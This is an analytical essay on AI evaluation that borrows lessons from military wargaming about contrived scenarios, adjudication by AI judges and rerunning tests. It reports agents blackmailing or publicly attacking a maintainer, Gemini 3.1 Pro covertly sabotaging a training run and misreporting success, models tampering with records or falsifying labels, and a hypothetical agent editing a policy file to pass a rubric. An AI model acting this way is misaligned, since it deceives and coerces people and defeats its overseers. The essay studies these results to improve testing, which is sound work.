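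| Model | Wrong labels, two options | Wrong labels, with an option to decline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 26.7% |

The first column overstates how readily these models falsify a record, because most of the wrong labels disappeared once the models had a proper way to object. (They could also have refused in the two-option version, and a few did, but the prompt demanded exactly one label.) The second column is more worrying in one respect, because those models gave a false answer even though they could have objected.

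The warning also mattered. When the researchers reversed it to say that "compliant" labels would train refusals away, Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts and the right answer were the same, so the model was evidently responding to how the label would be used.

### The quarrel over blackmail

The usual example of a cornered Red is Anthropic's 2025 blackmail study, whose designers deliberately closed off an email agent's other options. Its critics include Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute. They accept that the study shows models can produce harmful behaviour, but argue that it reveals little about how prone models are to blackmail, since nobody knows whether they would do it in a less contrived story.

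Research that uses written scenarios to test whether AI models misbehave has been compared to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed videos of his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. A scenario writer who keeps revising a story until the model misbehaves may be doing something similar.

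Summerfield and colleagues also argue that a cover story can make ordinary behavior look frightening. Suppose a model is instructed to recommend one dessert but also learns that another is better. It may waver between them, and nobody would be alarmed. They think many frightening results have this same structure, with shutdown or sabotage in place of dessert. They also compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being one.

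No model misbehaved in the blackmail study's control version, but that version removed both the threat and the conflict of goals. A control that kept the conflict but removed the harm would help show whether a model is choosing harm or just struggling to follow contradictory instructions.

It is also unclear whether real agents ever face such pressure, or need it to resort to coercion. Lynch and colleagues cite an incident in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind, though it could have accepted the rejection. One incident doesn't show how often this happens, but it makes it harder to dismiss coercion by AI agents as a product of contrived stories.

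A contrived scenario can also make a model look better behaved than it is. The original blackmail scenario is now well known, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in it. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, the blackmail rate rose to about 7%.

### The follow-up of summer 2026

The 2026 study, which Lynch also led, gave its models more freedom. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent on a project to remove certain internal representations from another AI model. In earlier messages, Gemini had objected that the removal would take away that model's ability to withdraw consent. The project leader had overruled Gemini and restricted its right to post.

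Gemini could have refused to continue or cancelled the job openly. In the study's transcript, it reasoned that the team would simply restart the job, and concluded, "The key, then, is to intervene subtly." It swapped a file so that the training run changed nothing, then reported success. It admitted the swap only when the project leader asked pointed questions. Gemini interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs, and hid what it had done in 11 of those 19. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised action in one of 20 runs. Ten other models never did so in a total of 200 runs, although many of them interfered and told the team.

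This is better evidence of a disposition than the blackmail result, because the models could object honestly, and most of those that interfered did. Gemini came up with the deception itself, but the designers' story contributed by giving it a grievance. The prompt told Gemini that it had become the team's technical lead "through competence, not formal appointment", and the files gave it a history of being overruled. Gemini also mentioned in 12 of the 20 runs that this might be a test.

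In another scenario, a company founder asked an agent to tidy up records that showed a suspicious $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. In the main transcript, GPT-5.5 refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite the board minutes. In some other runs, it went too far the other way and warned investors from the founder's own laptop.

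The researchers warn against reading such figures as a ranking. They were looking for failures and revised each scenario against particular models, mainly Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for the sabotage story. Another model may have scored low only because nobody searched as hard for a version that would make it fail. With 20 runs per model, a score of zero is also compatible with a true rate as high as 14%.

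### Where escalation in AI wargames comes from

The same argument is under way about AI models that play national leaders, and it began with older models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, in which five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, ran invented countries. All of them escalated early, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action.

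*Human vs. Machine*, by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 107 human experts that same year in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. For about half of the 21 possible actions, the models chose the action as often as the humans did, but they were more likely to escalate in the first move. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The models are now outdated, but it is still difficult to separate a model's behavior from the effect of its instructions.

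Payne's February 2026 study set off the current dispute. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, they chose from a list of actions that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

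Researchers have offered three explanations. Payne mainly blames the models and how companies train them. Panda and Reddie blame the texts that models learn from, because strategists have written much about threats and resolve but little about backing down or tolerating defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public statements, since deterrence depends on it. League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect the game's design.

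League and Dawson ran a crisis between two nuclear powers with AI players who set their own goals and described their moves freely. The players found ways out of the crisis, and did so again when Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told Red to resolve the border dispute on its own terms, the game escalated to nuclear use. If the game's setup explains the results, they write, the earlier studies measured the harness rather than the models.

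They ran each version only a few times, which they say is too few to settle the question. Suppose three runs had the goal and three didn't, and all three nuclear outcomes occurred in the runs with the goal. Even if the goal made no difference, that split would occur by chance one time in 20.

Payne's transcripts give the design explanation some support. In his scenario, one side was told that "this opportunity may not come again", and Claude repeatedly gave that phrase as its reason to press on. Accidents in the game could only make an action more aggressive, and both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars came from such accidents. The George Mason game also supports this explanation, since a model with a penalty for escalation made no nuclear threats.

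But the design can't be the only cause. In the same alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini quickly reached threats of strategic nuclear attack, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The most likely explanation is that models have different tendencies, which games bring out to different degrees.

Deadlines are one example. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time. In games with a deadline, it always did. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from the rest of the story. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) describes a better-controlled test with four models and 80 games per condition. War broke out in 65% of ordinary games and in every game where the players knew play would end after ten rounds. When players could communicate,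 the figure fell to 42.5%. Game theorists would expect a known last round to cause trouble, because nobody can punish a betrayal afterwards.

Wording also has an effect. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models on a dispute over Greenland. Framing the scenario around coercion raised the escalation rate from 10.7% to 28.6%, with increases in all eight models. The language of the prompt matters too. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. The game's rules are the same in both languages, so this result fits Panda and Reddie's explanation better than League and Dawson's.

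### Telling discovery from contrivance

League and Dawson propose an experiment to separate the explanations. It would keep the model version and scenario fixed, and vary whether players write their own moves or pick from a list, and whether they set their own goals or receive them. The four resulting versions of the game would take a few hundred runs in total. Testers of agents could vary their own scenarios in the same way. For instance, Gemini's sabotage story combines an ethical objection, a final decision by the boss, a restriction on posting and a job already in the queue. Removing one of these at a time would take four extra versions. At the study's usual 20 runs per version, that adds 80 runs per model.

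A scenario also needs a harmless way out that the agent could reasonably take. Payne's list included eight concessions, but a leader whose job is to win a contest has little reason to surrender. A better exit lets the agent stop without failing, as the option to decline did in the labelling test. The tester should confirm that the exit works and count how often the agent takes it. Misbehaviour deserves much more attention when the agent had a good exit available.

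Control scenarios test whether the supposed cause affects the model's behavior. A tester who thinks that a model cheats to protect its values can reverse what the cheating would achieve, as Lynch and colleagues did with the warning about labels. If the model cheats just as often, the explanation is wrong. The tester can also keep the conflict but remove the stakes, as with the two desserts, to check whether the model is merely confused.

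Finally, the role must be able to perform the act in reality. Russia can't cut the price of gas that it doesn't sell to Poland. A coding agent with permission to edit files could swap a file, so Gemini's sabotage passes this test. A model that launches missiles fails it, and Payne says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. A more realistic role for a model is advising an official who can reject its recommendation. League and Dawson want wargames to study teams of people and AI systems, including how far the people follow the AI's advice.

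## Who decides what happened: human adjudicators and AI judges

In the George Mason game, the AI-run Russia offered Poland better terms on gas, although Russia does not sell gas there. The people running the game could have struck the offer, ruled that it failed, or let it tempt the NATO players. Each ruling would have led to a different next turn. In an agent evaluation, the adjudicator's ruling is usually the score.

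### From rulebook to judgement

In 1824 a Prussian artillery lieutenant, Georg von Reisswitz, published the rules of Kriegsspiel (German for "war game"). *Kriegsspiel dice* (2024) describes players moving half-battalions, cavalry squadrons and guns over detailed maps while umpires worked out the results in two-minute steps. Karl von Müffling, who had been responsible for Prussia's first topographical survey, liked the game so much that within weeks he obtained a royal order for every regiment to buy a set and play regularly in winter, according to *The Prussian "Kriegsspiel"* (2019).

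The umpires mostly applied rules. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* (Turnitsa, 2016) explains that the original tables gave the expected casualties from musket fire at a given range over a given time. It describes the tables as working without dice, though other histories credit Reisswitz with introducing dice. Wargamers now call this rigid adjudication, in which the rules, tables or computer model produce a result that nobody may change.

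The procedures grew to cover every detail of movement and combat. *Distant History (including First Generation war games)* describes how players began to use and abuse the rules to win, until "tactical reality gave way to the rule book". In 1873 Jakob Meckel complained that the game's many rigid elements kept people from using it. Three years later the German general Julius von Verdy du Vernois proposed that umpires judge for themselves how a fight would end. They could state the odds and roll an ordinary die, or do without dice. This approach is now known as free adjudication, and the International Kriegsspiel Society calls Verdy its most famous advocate.

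Semi-rigid adjudication lies between the two. The rules produce a result, but the lead adjudicator may modify or overrule it.

Each method has drawbacks. Suppose Red mines the strait in the convoy game, and the adjudicator has a table in which mines of this kind sink one ship in ten. A rigid adjudicator applies the table, so every Blue player gets the same ruling and can check it. But if Red only pretends to have laid mines, the table has no row for the bluff. A free adjudicator can rule that the merchant captains refuse to sail, which is more informative than a list of losses, but another adjudicator might have ruled that they sail anyway. Turnitsa considers the ability to handle unforeseen moves the great strength of free adjudication, and its openness to opinion and bias a weakness.

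He also calls free adjudication slow, although Verdy wanted it in order to speed the game up. Both are probably right, because Verdy was comparing an experienced officer with a thick book of tables, whereas today a computer can work through the tables while a room of experts argues. Turnitsa thinks semi-rigid adjudication can be slower still, because the staff have to enter data into the system and then discuss the results. AI judges mostly remove this disagreement about speed, because a model can make a free ruling very quickly.

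In a matrix game, players say what they want to do and argue why it should succeed, and their opponents argue why it should not. The referee uses the arguments to set a probability of success, then rolls a die. The only experiment on AI judges and wargame methods used a version of this game.

### The adjudicator as a player

Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that common methods break down on novel problems "for which we have little experience or data", such as information warfare or a regional nuclear conflict, and in games meant to explore a situation rather than teach officers about one that everybody understands. He attributes this to designers assuming that adjudicators are impartial controllers when they are "dominant players", and treating the players' decisions as the game's main product.

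An adjudicator dominates a wargame because everyone else has to treat his rulings as what happened. The control cell in Millennium Challenge had an obvious stake in its ruling, since it decided how many ships had sunk by working backward from the fleet it needed. But Downes-Martin's point applies just as much to an honest umpire with no stake in the outcome.

Suppose an umpire believes that propaganda rarely changes anyone's mind. Red tries two propaganda campaigns, the umpire rules both times that they achieved little, and Red sensibly stops. The sponsor then reads in the report that experienced officers, given a free choice, saw little use for propaganda, and mistakes the umpire's opinion for the officers' judgment. Somebody would probably have objected to a doubtful ruling on an artillery duel, as Blue's air commanders did when their aircraft performed so badly at night, but the players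 know no more about propaganda than the umpire does. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022), the proceedings of a Naval War College forum, reports that wargamers there found such effects hard to adjudicate largely because there are no rules or tables for them.

Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, studied records of Cold War games involving senior American policymakers and found that they were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The forum also discussed one of the few exceptions, in which a team playing the Soviet Union submitted a pre-emptive strike as a contingency order, and the strike went ahead without the team having to give the final order. A participant thought the control cell should have asked whether the players still wanted the strike, since it is "much easier to draft a contingent order than to actually give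 the order". The players said that they could not think of anything else to do and might have held back with more time to talk. If only a few games in an archive end in nuclear use, one ruling by a control cell makes up a noticeable share of the evidence on how it happens.

Downes-Martin proposes that analysts study the adjudicators' behaviour in the same way as the players'. In response to his second complaint, he also proposes recording why players decided as they did and treating those reasons as the main result. Pete Pellegrino made a milder point at the 2022 forum, warning colleagues not to focus on adjudicated outcomes at the expense of players' decisions. Downes-Martin also distrusts the decisions when they are taken without the reasons behind them. If an umpire wrongly tells Blue that its escorts are sunk, Blue's retreat shows very little about real convoys, but its reasons for retreating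 may still be useful.

Part of this argument applies to AI judges. A judge that grades a finished transcript heavily influences the reported result but cannot change what the agent did. A model that simulates the environment while the agent works has an umpire's power, because its replies determine what the agent can do next. Some evaluations use AI models for both jobs, so no human has independently decided what happened or how good it was.

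### Rulings nobody wrote down

Wargamers call one common fault of adjudication the "hand wave". In the essay that Weuve and colleagues reprint, Rubel defines it as letting something happen that breaks the laws of physics or the rules of the game, because the umpires are working at too general a level to notice. For example, they may let a marine brigade join up at sea with equipment stored on other ships, although nobody has shown that this can be done. They may also skip detailed supply calculations or guess at a unit's effectiveness.

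If the brigade gets its equipment at sea, lands two days early and wins, the report may credit the plan for a victory that depended on the umpire's generosity. Rubel says senior readers are unlikely to be able to tell.

He would still allow hand waves, because a game about equipment that does not exist yet has to assume how well the equipment works. But he wants the game director to insist that umpires keep track of the major assumptions behind each ruling. Analysts can then trace a result back to its assumptions and decline to draw a conclusion where the assumptions are too weak. Weuve and colleagues add that an undocumented hand wave can mislead by allowing unrealistic play or by preventing realistic play.

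Rubel calls the cure "simple, if not easy". Umpires are short of time, so they often tell Blue how much of its force it has lost without explaining why. They may not know exactly why themselves, because they relied on professional judgement. If Blue asks, they tell it to stay out of "the tactical weeds". Blue then plans its next move based on a guess. The information is missing only because of how the staff ran the game, so the guesswork doesn't realistically imitate the confusion of war.

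Players' opinions are not much help in judging the umpiring. Tom Mouat, a British officer who heads a military wargaming school, warns in his teaching slides against concluding "I won; therefore, the game is good!" or the opposite. He also lists mistakes and speed among the things to watch in adjudication. Wargamers often say that players will accept a defeat if they understand why they lost, but Epstein, who repeats the saying, could not trace it to a published source.

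An AI judge should write down the assumptions behind every ruling, since it can do so with much less effort than a busy umpire. Suppose an agent has to refund a customer and notify her. The transcript shows that the agent called the email tool, but no confirmation came back. If the judge passes the agent, it is assuming that the email went out. If it lists that assumption, a person can check the outbox.

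Such a list is more useful than a general explanation of the score, which may not reflect how the judge reached it. Someone can check whether an email left the outbox, whatever the judge's actual reasoning was. Epstein recommends logging the reasons for every verdict and having people check a sample.

### Grading by rule, rubric, judgement or panel

Every evaluation that uses an AI judge has an adjudication method, even if its designers never chose one. Epstein matches the adjudication methods used in wargaming to four ways of grading, shown here for an agent that handles a refund.

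| Wargame method | AI grading | In the refund test |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid | Fixed scoring rule | The agent passes if the database shows a refund of the right amount |
| Semi-rigid | Rubric the judge may adjust | The refund earns 7 points out of 10, and the judge may add or subtract up to 2 with a stated reason |
| Free | Holistic grading | The judge reads the transcript and picks a mark out of 10 |
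| Panel | Jury of judges | Four judges mark the transcript and the median counts |

Evaluators can combine a panel with any of the other methods. Many evaluators put a rubric in the judge's prompt and let the judge choose the score. Epstein considers this closest to free adjudication, although it looks semi-rigid. The rubric guides what the judge considers but doesn't determine the score.

A grader that applies a fixed rule repeats any mistake the rule's author made. The CORE-Bench grader that rejected a correctly rounded answer would have done so on every run. Judges with more freedom make less predictable mistakes. The research that Epstein reviews found that AI judges can favour an answer because of the order in which they see it, because it is longer, or because they wrote it themselves. It also found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, so evaluators kept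 using AI judges. Most later studies have looked for a better judge or a better way to combine several judges. Epstein found no study that varied only how much freedom the judge has.

### Failures that are not on the rubric

A rubric lists what its author expects. For the refund test, it might give a point each for checking the customer's identity, reading the policy, refunding the right amount and being polite. An agent could find that the policy forbids the refund, edit the policy file to permit it, and still score four out of four by doing everything on the list. Ten judges would probably agree on that score, since every item has a clear answer, and their agreement would make the result look more reliable.

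The fault can also lower a good agent's score. If the refund request is fraudulent and the agent refuses it and alerts a supervisor, it may lose the point for refunding the right amount. Epstein reports a real case from AusClinBench, his benchmark on Australian clinical policy. Some answer keys required a recommendation, so an honest answer that the evidence did not favour either option was marked wrong.

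Downes-Martin warns that methods which presuppose understanding prevent discovery. Epstein draws a general prediction from this: as a rubric becomes more specific, judges should agree with each other more and catch less of the behaviour that its author did not foresee. Nobody has tested this yet. Epstein proposes to take a clinical evaluation, write its rubric at three levels of detail, and plant legitimate but unlisted behaviour, such as an honest refusal, in the answers. He would then measure how often the judges agree and how often they recognise the planted behaviour.

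Testers can use this method before the result is known, by mixing a few transcripts with known failures that the rubric doesn't list into the ones they are grading and checking whether the judge notices. They can also ask the judge, separately from the score, whether the agent did anything important that the rubric doesn't mention. This brings back some of the inconsistency of free judgement, but a person can check a false alarm in a few minutes, and without the question the run with the edited policy file would have received full marks.

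Agreement can mislead even without a rubric. On another AusClinBench item, eight AI systems gave the same wrong answer. An AI model auditing the answer key accepted that answer even though it contradicted the original policy document.

### 378 actions on the same dice

Epstein's experiment, from October 2026, tests how much the adjudication method affects an AI judge's rulings. It uses a matrix-style exercise about the aftermath of the July break-in at Hugging Face. Seven roles, including the AI lab, the investigators, a regulator and the next generation of AI agents, act over six turns, each representing a month. Their actions come from a fixed script, not from AI models.

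A player states an action, its chance of success, and points for and against it. The adjudicator sets a difficulty and a modifier, which is a bonus or penalty. The action succeeds if the roll of a twenty-sided die plus the modifier is at least as high as the difficulty. Epstein had 378 actions from nine games of 42 actions each. He had different adjudicators rule on all of them again, using the original die rolls.

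Under the rigid method, a formula turns the stated odds into a difficulty:

difficulty = (100 − stated percentage) / 5, rounded, + 1

The modifier is the number of points in favour minus the number against, limited to 3 either way, plus any adjustment for the player's resources.

In Epstein's worked example, a player claims a 60% chance of success. The difficulty is 40 / 5 + 1 = 9, and the modifier is +2. The die shows 10, for a total of 12, which is more than 9, so the action succeeds. Epstein then gave the same action and roll to Gemini 3.1 Pro as a free judge. It set the difficulty at 12 with no modifier, so the action failed.

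The rulebook gave this player a 70% chance, because any roll of 7 or higher would succeed. Gemini gave the player 45%. The two rulings lead to different outcomes only on a roll of 7 to 11, which happens a quarter of the time. Epstein counts changed outcomes, so his figures leave out many cases in which the judges disagreed about the odds but the roll produced the same outcome under both rulings.

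He compared four kinds of adjudicator: a rigid rulebook, a semi-rigid judge, a free judge and a panel. The semi-rigid judge started from the rulebook's numbers and could adjust them within limits if it gave a reason. The free judge received the same information but set the difficulty itself and treated the stated odds as one more claim. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each served as a semi-rigid judge and as a free judge. The panel consisted of those two models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6, all ruling freely, and the median ruling decided the outcome.

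Epstein first combined the panel's rulings by taking the median difficulty and the median modifier separately. On one action, the four judges gave difficulties of 14, 11, 17 and 12 and modifiers of 3, 3, 9 and 6. The resulting chances of success were 50%, 65%, 65% and 75%, so the judges disagreed less than their difficulty scores alone would suggest. He later switched to taking the median of the judges' chances of success. The two methods gave different rulings on 307 of the 378 actions, which is a concern for anyone who averages several sub-scores from several judges.

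### The same judge, asked twice

In the experiment's most useful comparison, Epstein ran each single judge again on the same actions and counted how many outcomes changed.

| Judge | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Some of this was predictable, since a judge that starts from the same number each time should vary less, but the size of the gap was not. A free judge changed about one outcome in seven with no new information, and neither judge was less consistent when semi-rigid than when free in any of the nine games.

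The semi-rigid judges did more than copy the rulebook. Gemini kept the rulebook's difficulty on 93% of actions. Opus 5 kept it on only 16%, but it made much the same adjustments each time and was, if anything, more consistent than Gemini.

Replacing one model with the other changed 7.7% of outcomes under the semi-rigid method and 17.5% under the free one. But even two identical judges would disagree about as often as each disagrees with itself. Epstein puts this expected disagreement at 4.4% and 14.7%, so the difference between the models accounts for roughly 3 percentage points under either method. Even that estimate is uncertain, because its range included zero when he tested it by leaving out one game at a time.

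On these figures, if an evaluator found that two free judges disagreed on 17% of cases, most of that disagreement would remain whichever judge they chose, even if they spent weeks working out which was better.

### How a steady pass count hides changed rulings

The panel changed the rulebook's result for 40 of the 378 actions, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Most of these changes cancelled out, so the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279, and the totals alone understate the panel's effect. The other judges show the same pattern to varying degrees.

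| Adjudicator | Actions passed | Failures turned into passes | Passes turned into failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook | 271 | – | – |
| Semi-rigid, Opus 5 | 258 | 3 | 16 |
| Semi-rigid, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 279 | 13 | 5 |
| Free, Opus 5 | 280 | 28 | 19 |
| Free, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 251 | 12 | 32 |
| Panel | 279 | 24 | 16 |

The panel and the semi-rigid Gemini judge passed exactly the same number of actions, though the panel had overturned more than twice as many of the rulebook's outcomes. (Epstein did not run the panel a second time, so nobody knows how many of its 40 changes it would have made again.)

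Whether this matters depends on how people use the grades. If they only want to know roughly how often an agent succeeds, a stable total may be good enough. But developers also read the individual failures to decide what to fix. If two judges each fail 30 transcripts out of 100, but not the same 30, engineers will work on different problems depending on which judge they use.

Inconsistent judging matters even more when failures are rare. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 transcripts, ten of which contain a real violation. If it wrongly flags 3% of the clean ones, it adds about 30 false alarms to at most ten correct flags. On a second run, it may flag a similar number of transcripts, but largely different ones. Real violations may be clearer than the moves in Epstein's exercise, many of which were deliberately close calls, so his percentages can't simply be applied to a safety test. Running the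 judge again on the same transcripts would show whether its flags change in this way.

Epstein also checked whether changed rulings affected the exercise's published findings. One finding, that a condition on releasing future AI agents is adopted, depended on the combined effect of 190 rulings. It had occurred in all nine games, and it did so again on every adjudicator's first run, but in only eight games on one repeat run. Another finding, that the next generation of agents takes up its predecessors' work, depended on 15 rulings. It occurred in six games under the rulebook and nine under the panel. The number of games changed every time a judge ruled again, rising once and falling three times.

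He concludes that evaluators should count how many rulings each finding rests on before arguing about the judge. The advice is sound, but the count does not fully explain how much a finding moves when the judge changes. A third finding rested on only 11 rulings and moved less than the one that rested on 15. How close each ruling was must matter too. An action that succeeds on any roll above 2 would still succeed under most other judges.

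The panel's disagreements and stated confidence did not show which outcomes were fragile. Epstein expected the panel to overturn the rulebook most often where its members disagreed most, but the correlation was 0.02. Each member could also answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings, and the lowest confidence any of them reported was 0.56 on a scale up to 1. Mouat reads "not sure" votes from human players as a sign that a result is important and divisive. With AI judges like these, a tester who sends a human reviewer only the cases the judge marks as doubtful may send none.

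### A consistent judge can still be wrong

A rulebook gives the same ruling every time, even when the rule is bad. Epstein's rulebook, for example, bases an action's difficulty on the player's own estimate of success. A player who claims a 90% chance faces a difficulty of 3, while one who claims 30% for the same action faces 15, so the rule consistently rewards players who overstate their chances. An evaluation would have the same flaw if an agent's confidence in its work set its own pass mark. Epstein acknowledges that rigid adjudication in the Naval War College's sense uses tables that do not depend on what a player claims.

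The semi-rigid judges started from the player's stated odds, so they were consistent partly because they followed the player's claim. With Gemini, the correlation between the stated odds and the difficulty was −0.93 under the semi-rigid method, close to the −1 that would result from simply converting the odds into a difficulty. Under the free method it was −0.31. Free judges may have been inconsistent partly because they were trying to assess the action for themselves. A better rulebook might make judges consistent without biasing them toward the player's claim, but this experiment can't show that.

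The exercise has no correct answers to compare the rulings with, and no human experts have ruled on the same actions. On average, the players claimed a 59% chance of success, while the rulebook gave them 74% and every AI judge gave them at least 67%. This gap could mean that the judges are too lenient or that the players underestimated their chances.

The evidence is also narrow, since it all comes from one exercise and many of the same actions recur across its nine games. The players follow a script and never react to a ruling, so the experiment measures a judge's effect on single outcomes, not on the course of a game. Some of the inconsistency may come from providers updating their models, since Epstein made the repeat runs six weeks after the first and had not fixed the exact model versions. He founded the Long Game Project, the consultancy that built the exercise and could profit if more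 people adopt these methods. He discloses this and offers his records on request, but the exercise software is not public.

For AI evaluation, the largest limitation is that Epstein has not yet tried the four methods on an ordinary rubric-graded task. Deciding whether an imaginary regulator gets its way is different from deciding whether code works. A judge with a firm starting point would probably be more consistent there too, but the difference could be much smaller than 7 to 13 points. Anyone with a rubric and a set of old transcripts can check this for their own test by grading the transcripts twice.

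### The adjudication statement

Epstein would use code to settle everything it can before using a judge, such as whether the agent made a required tool call or kept to its limits. If the judge then controls 15% of a simple additive score, changing the judge can move the total by at most 15% of the maximum. That change could still reverse the order of two agents with similar scores, or push one of them below a pass mark.

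For whatever is left to the judge, he proposes that every evaluation publish a short adjudication statement with eight items:

1. The method, including how far the judge may depart from the rubric, whether it may abstain, and how abstentions count.
2. The exact judge: the model version, provider, settings and harness.
3. The text of the rubric and the order in which the judge saw the items.
4. How often the members of a panel agree or, for a single judge, how many rulings change when another developer's model grades the same items.
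5. How much of the final score, or of its variation, is due to the judge.
6. The size of any human audit, who carried it out, and how often they disagreed with the judge.
7. The number of rulings behind each headline conclusion.
8. How many rulings the same judge changes when it grades the same items again.

Epstein says that evaluators can fill in most of this list from records they already keep, and that only the last item needs a new run. That seems optimistic, because the human audit takes people's time and item 4 needs a second judge. The audit is also the only item that gives direct evidence of whether the rulings are right. The list leaves out how often the judge catches a failure that the rubric doesn't cover, although Epstein discusses that problem elsewhere in the paper and evaluators could measure it with the planted transcripts.

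He fills in the statement for his own experiment and discloses that he did not record the exact model versions or the settings that control how random their output is. He writes "None" under human audit and adds a plan for two wargamers to rule on 40 of the actions without seeing the AI judges' decisions.

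## Rerunning an exercise until the result is acceptable

An agent's behaviour and an AI judge's rulings both vary from run to run, so anyone who dislikes a result can often get a different one by rerunning the evaluation. Wargamers are also tempted to do this, though rerunning a wargame takes far more resources.

Most reruns are done for legitimate reasons. If the test environment crashes halfway through, testers can't learn much about the agent without running the test again. They may also repeat a run to find out how much of the first result was luck, or change one assumption to see whether the result depends on it. A long exercise may still have later phases to run, as when the organisers of Millennium Challenge refloated their fleet.

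Testers script the result when they replace an unwelcome one with a rerun. Their motives are hard to judge, even for themselves, but it helps to ask whether they would have rerun the exercise if they had liked the first result, and whether the report still includes that result.

### The dice at Midway

Wargaming's most famous case is the Japanese navy's rehearsal of its attack on Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku gathered his senior commanders aboard the battleship Yamato from 1 to 4 May 1942 to play through the coming attack. His chief of staff, Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, ran the game and was its chief umpire.

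Fuchida Mitsuo, who commanded the carrier Akagi's aircraft and attended all four days, described what Ugaki did in a book about the battle that he later wrote with Okumiya Masatake. In their account, American bombers based on Midway attacked the Japanese carriers after the carriers had sent their planes to attack the island. An umpire rolled dice and scored nine hits, which was enough to sink both Akagi and Kaga, according to the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021). Ugaki cut the hits to three, so only Kaga sank, and Kaga reappeared in a later game about New Caledonia and Fiji. Fuchida complained that Ugaki frequently set aside the umpires' rulings, and that every operation in the games succeeded "without the slightest difficulty".

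Ugaki had a defensible reason for overruling the dice. In the real battle a month later, B-17 bombers from Midway dropped dozens of bombs at the carriers and all of them missed. High-altitude bombers of the time could not reliably hit a warship manoeuvring at speed, so Rob Doane, the museum's curator, considers the ruling sound. It is less clear why three was the right number of hits, and no record of the game survives to explain it. An umpire who distrusts the bombing table should correct it before anyone rolls, then accept the next roll whichever side it helps.

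Historians have also become wary of Fuchida. He claimed that the Japanese carriers had planes on deck, minutes from launching, when American dive bombers struck, but official records show the planes were still in the hangars. He also falsely claimed to have attended Japan's surrender aboard USS Missouri. Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully, whose book *Shattered Sword* did much to correct the story about the planes, are at least as critical of the wargame as Fuchida was, calling it "four days of scripted silliness". But the museum knows of no other witness to the changed dice, and Fuchida was writing for Japanese readers who were critical of their wartime leaders.

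The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway* gives a more dramatic version of the story. In it, the officer playing the American side did what Admiral Nimitz later did in the real battle, with very similar results. The umpire ruled his actions "impossible", and the Japanese side's losses were reversed.

Peter Perla thinks the changed dice mattered much less than the navy's failure to deal with a question about its flank. *Japanese Midway Wargame* (Galarneau, 1991), a post to an online discussion group, quotes the passage from his book *The Art of Wargaming*. Fuchida and Okumiya also report that during the game somebody asked what the carriers would do if an American carrier force appeared on their flank while they were attacking Midway. Ugaki himself warned that this possibility needed more thought. In June, American carriers were waiting northeast of the atoll, and on the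 first day of the battle American aircraft destroyed Akagi, Kaga and a third carrier, Soryu.

A useful rerun would have tested that weak point again. Ugaki could have thrown out all nine hits and then replayed the attack with American carriers on the flank. Restoring Kaga for a game about Fiji was harmless in itself, since that game needed a fleet, but it did not test the weak point.

### Twenty-four invasions of Taiwan

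The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation, has repeated a wargame much more openly. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes 24 games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026.

In one of these games, the Chinese player tried to defend the mainland coast and invade Taiwan at the same time, and lost the invasion fleet in a single turn. Although this result would have been very welcome to an American audience, the team played the scenario again with other Chinese strategies and found that the quick defeat was an outlier. The team writes that it would have drawn a badly mistaken conclusion from the first game alone.

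The team built a base scenario from the assumptions it thought most likely and played it three times. China did badly each time, so most of the other games changed the assumptions in its favour. For example, a long-range American missile could not hit ships at sea, the United States entered the war late, or Taiwan's army was slow to react. Two scenarios were more extreme. In one, Taiwan fought alone. The other, nicknamed Ragnarok, kept American aircraft out of Japan, and the team designed it to see what would overturn the main finding.

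| Scenario | Games | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely assumptions | 3 | Two clear Chinese defeats, one stalemate going against China |
| Assumptions that favour China | 18 | Three clear Chinese defeats, seven stalemates going against China, three going its way, two undecided, three not accounted for |
| Assumptions that favour Taiwan and its allies | 1 | Clear Chinese defeat |
| Taiwan fights alone | 1 | Chinese victory |
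| Ragnarok | 1 | Chinese victory |

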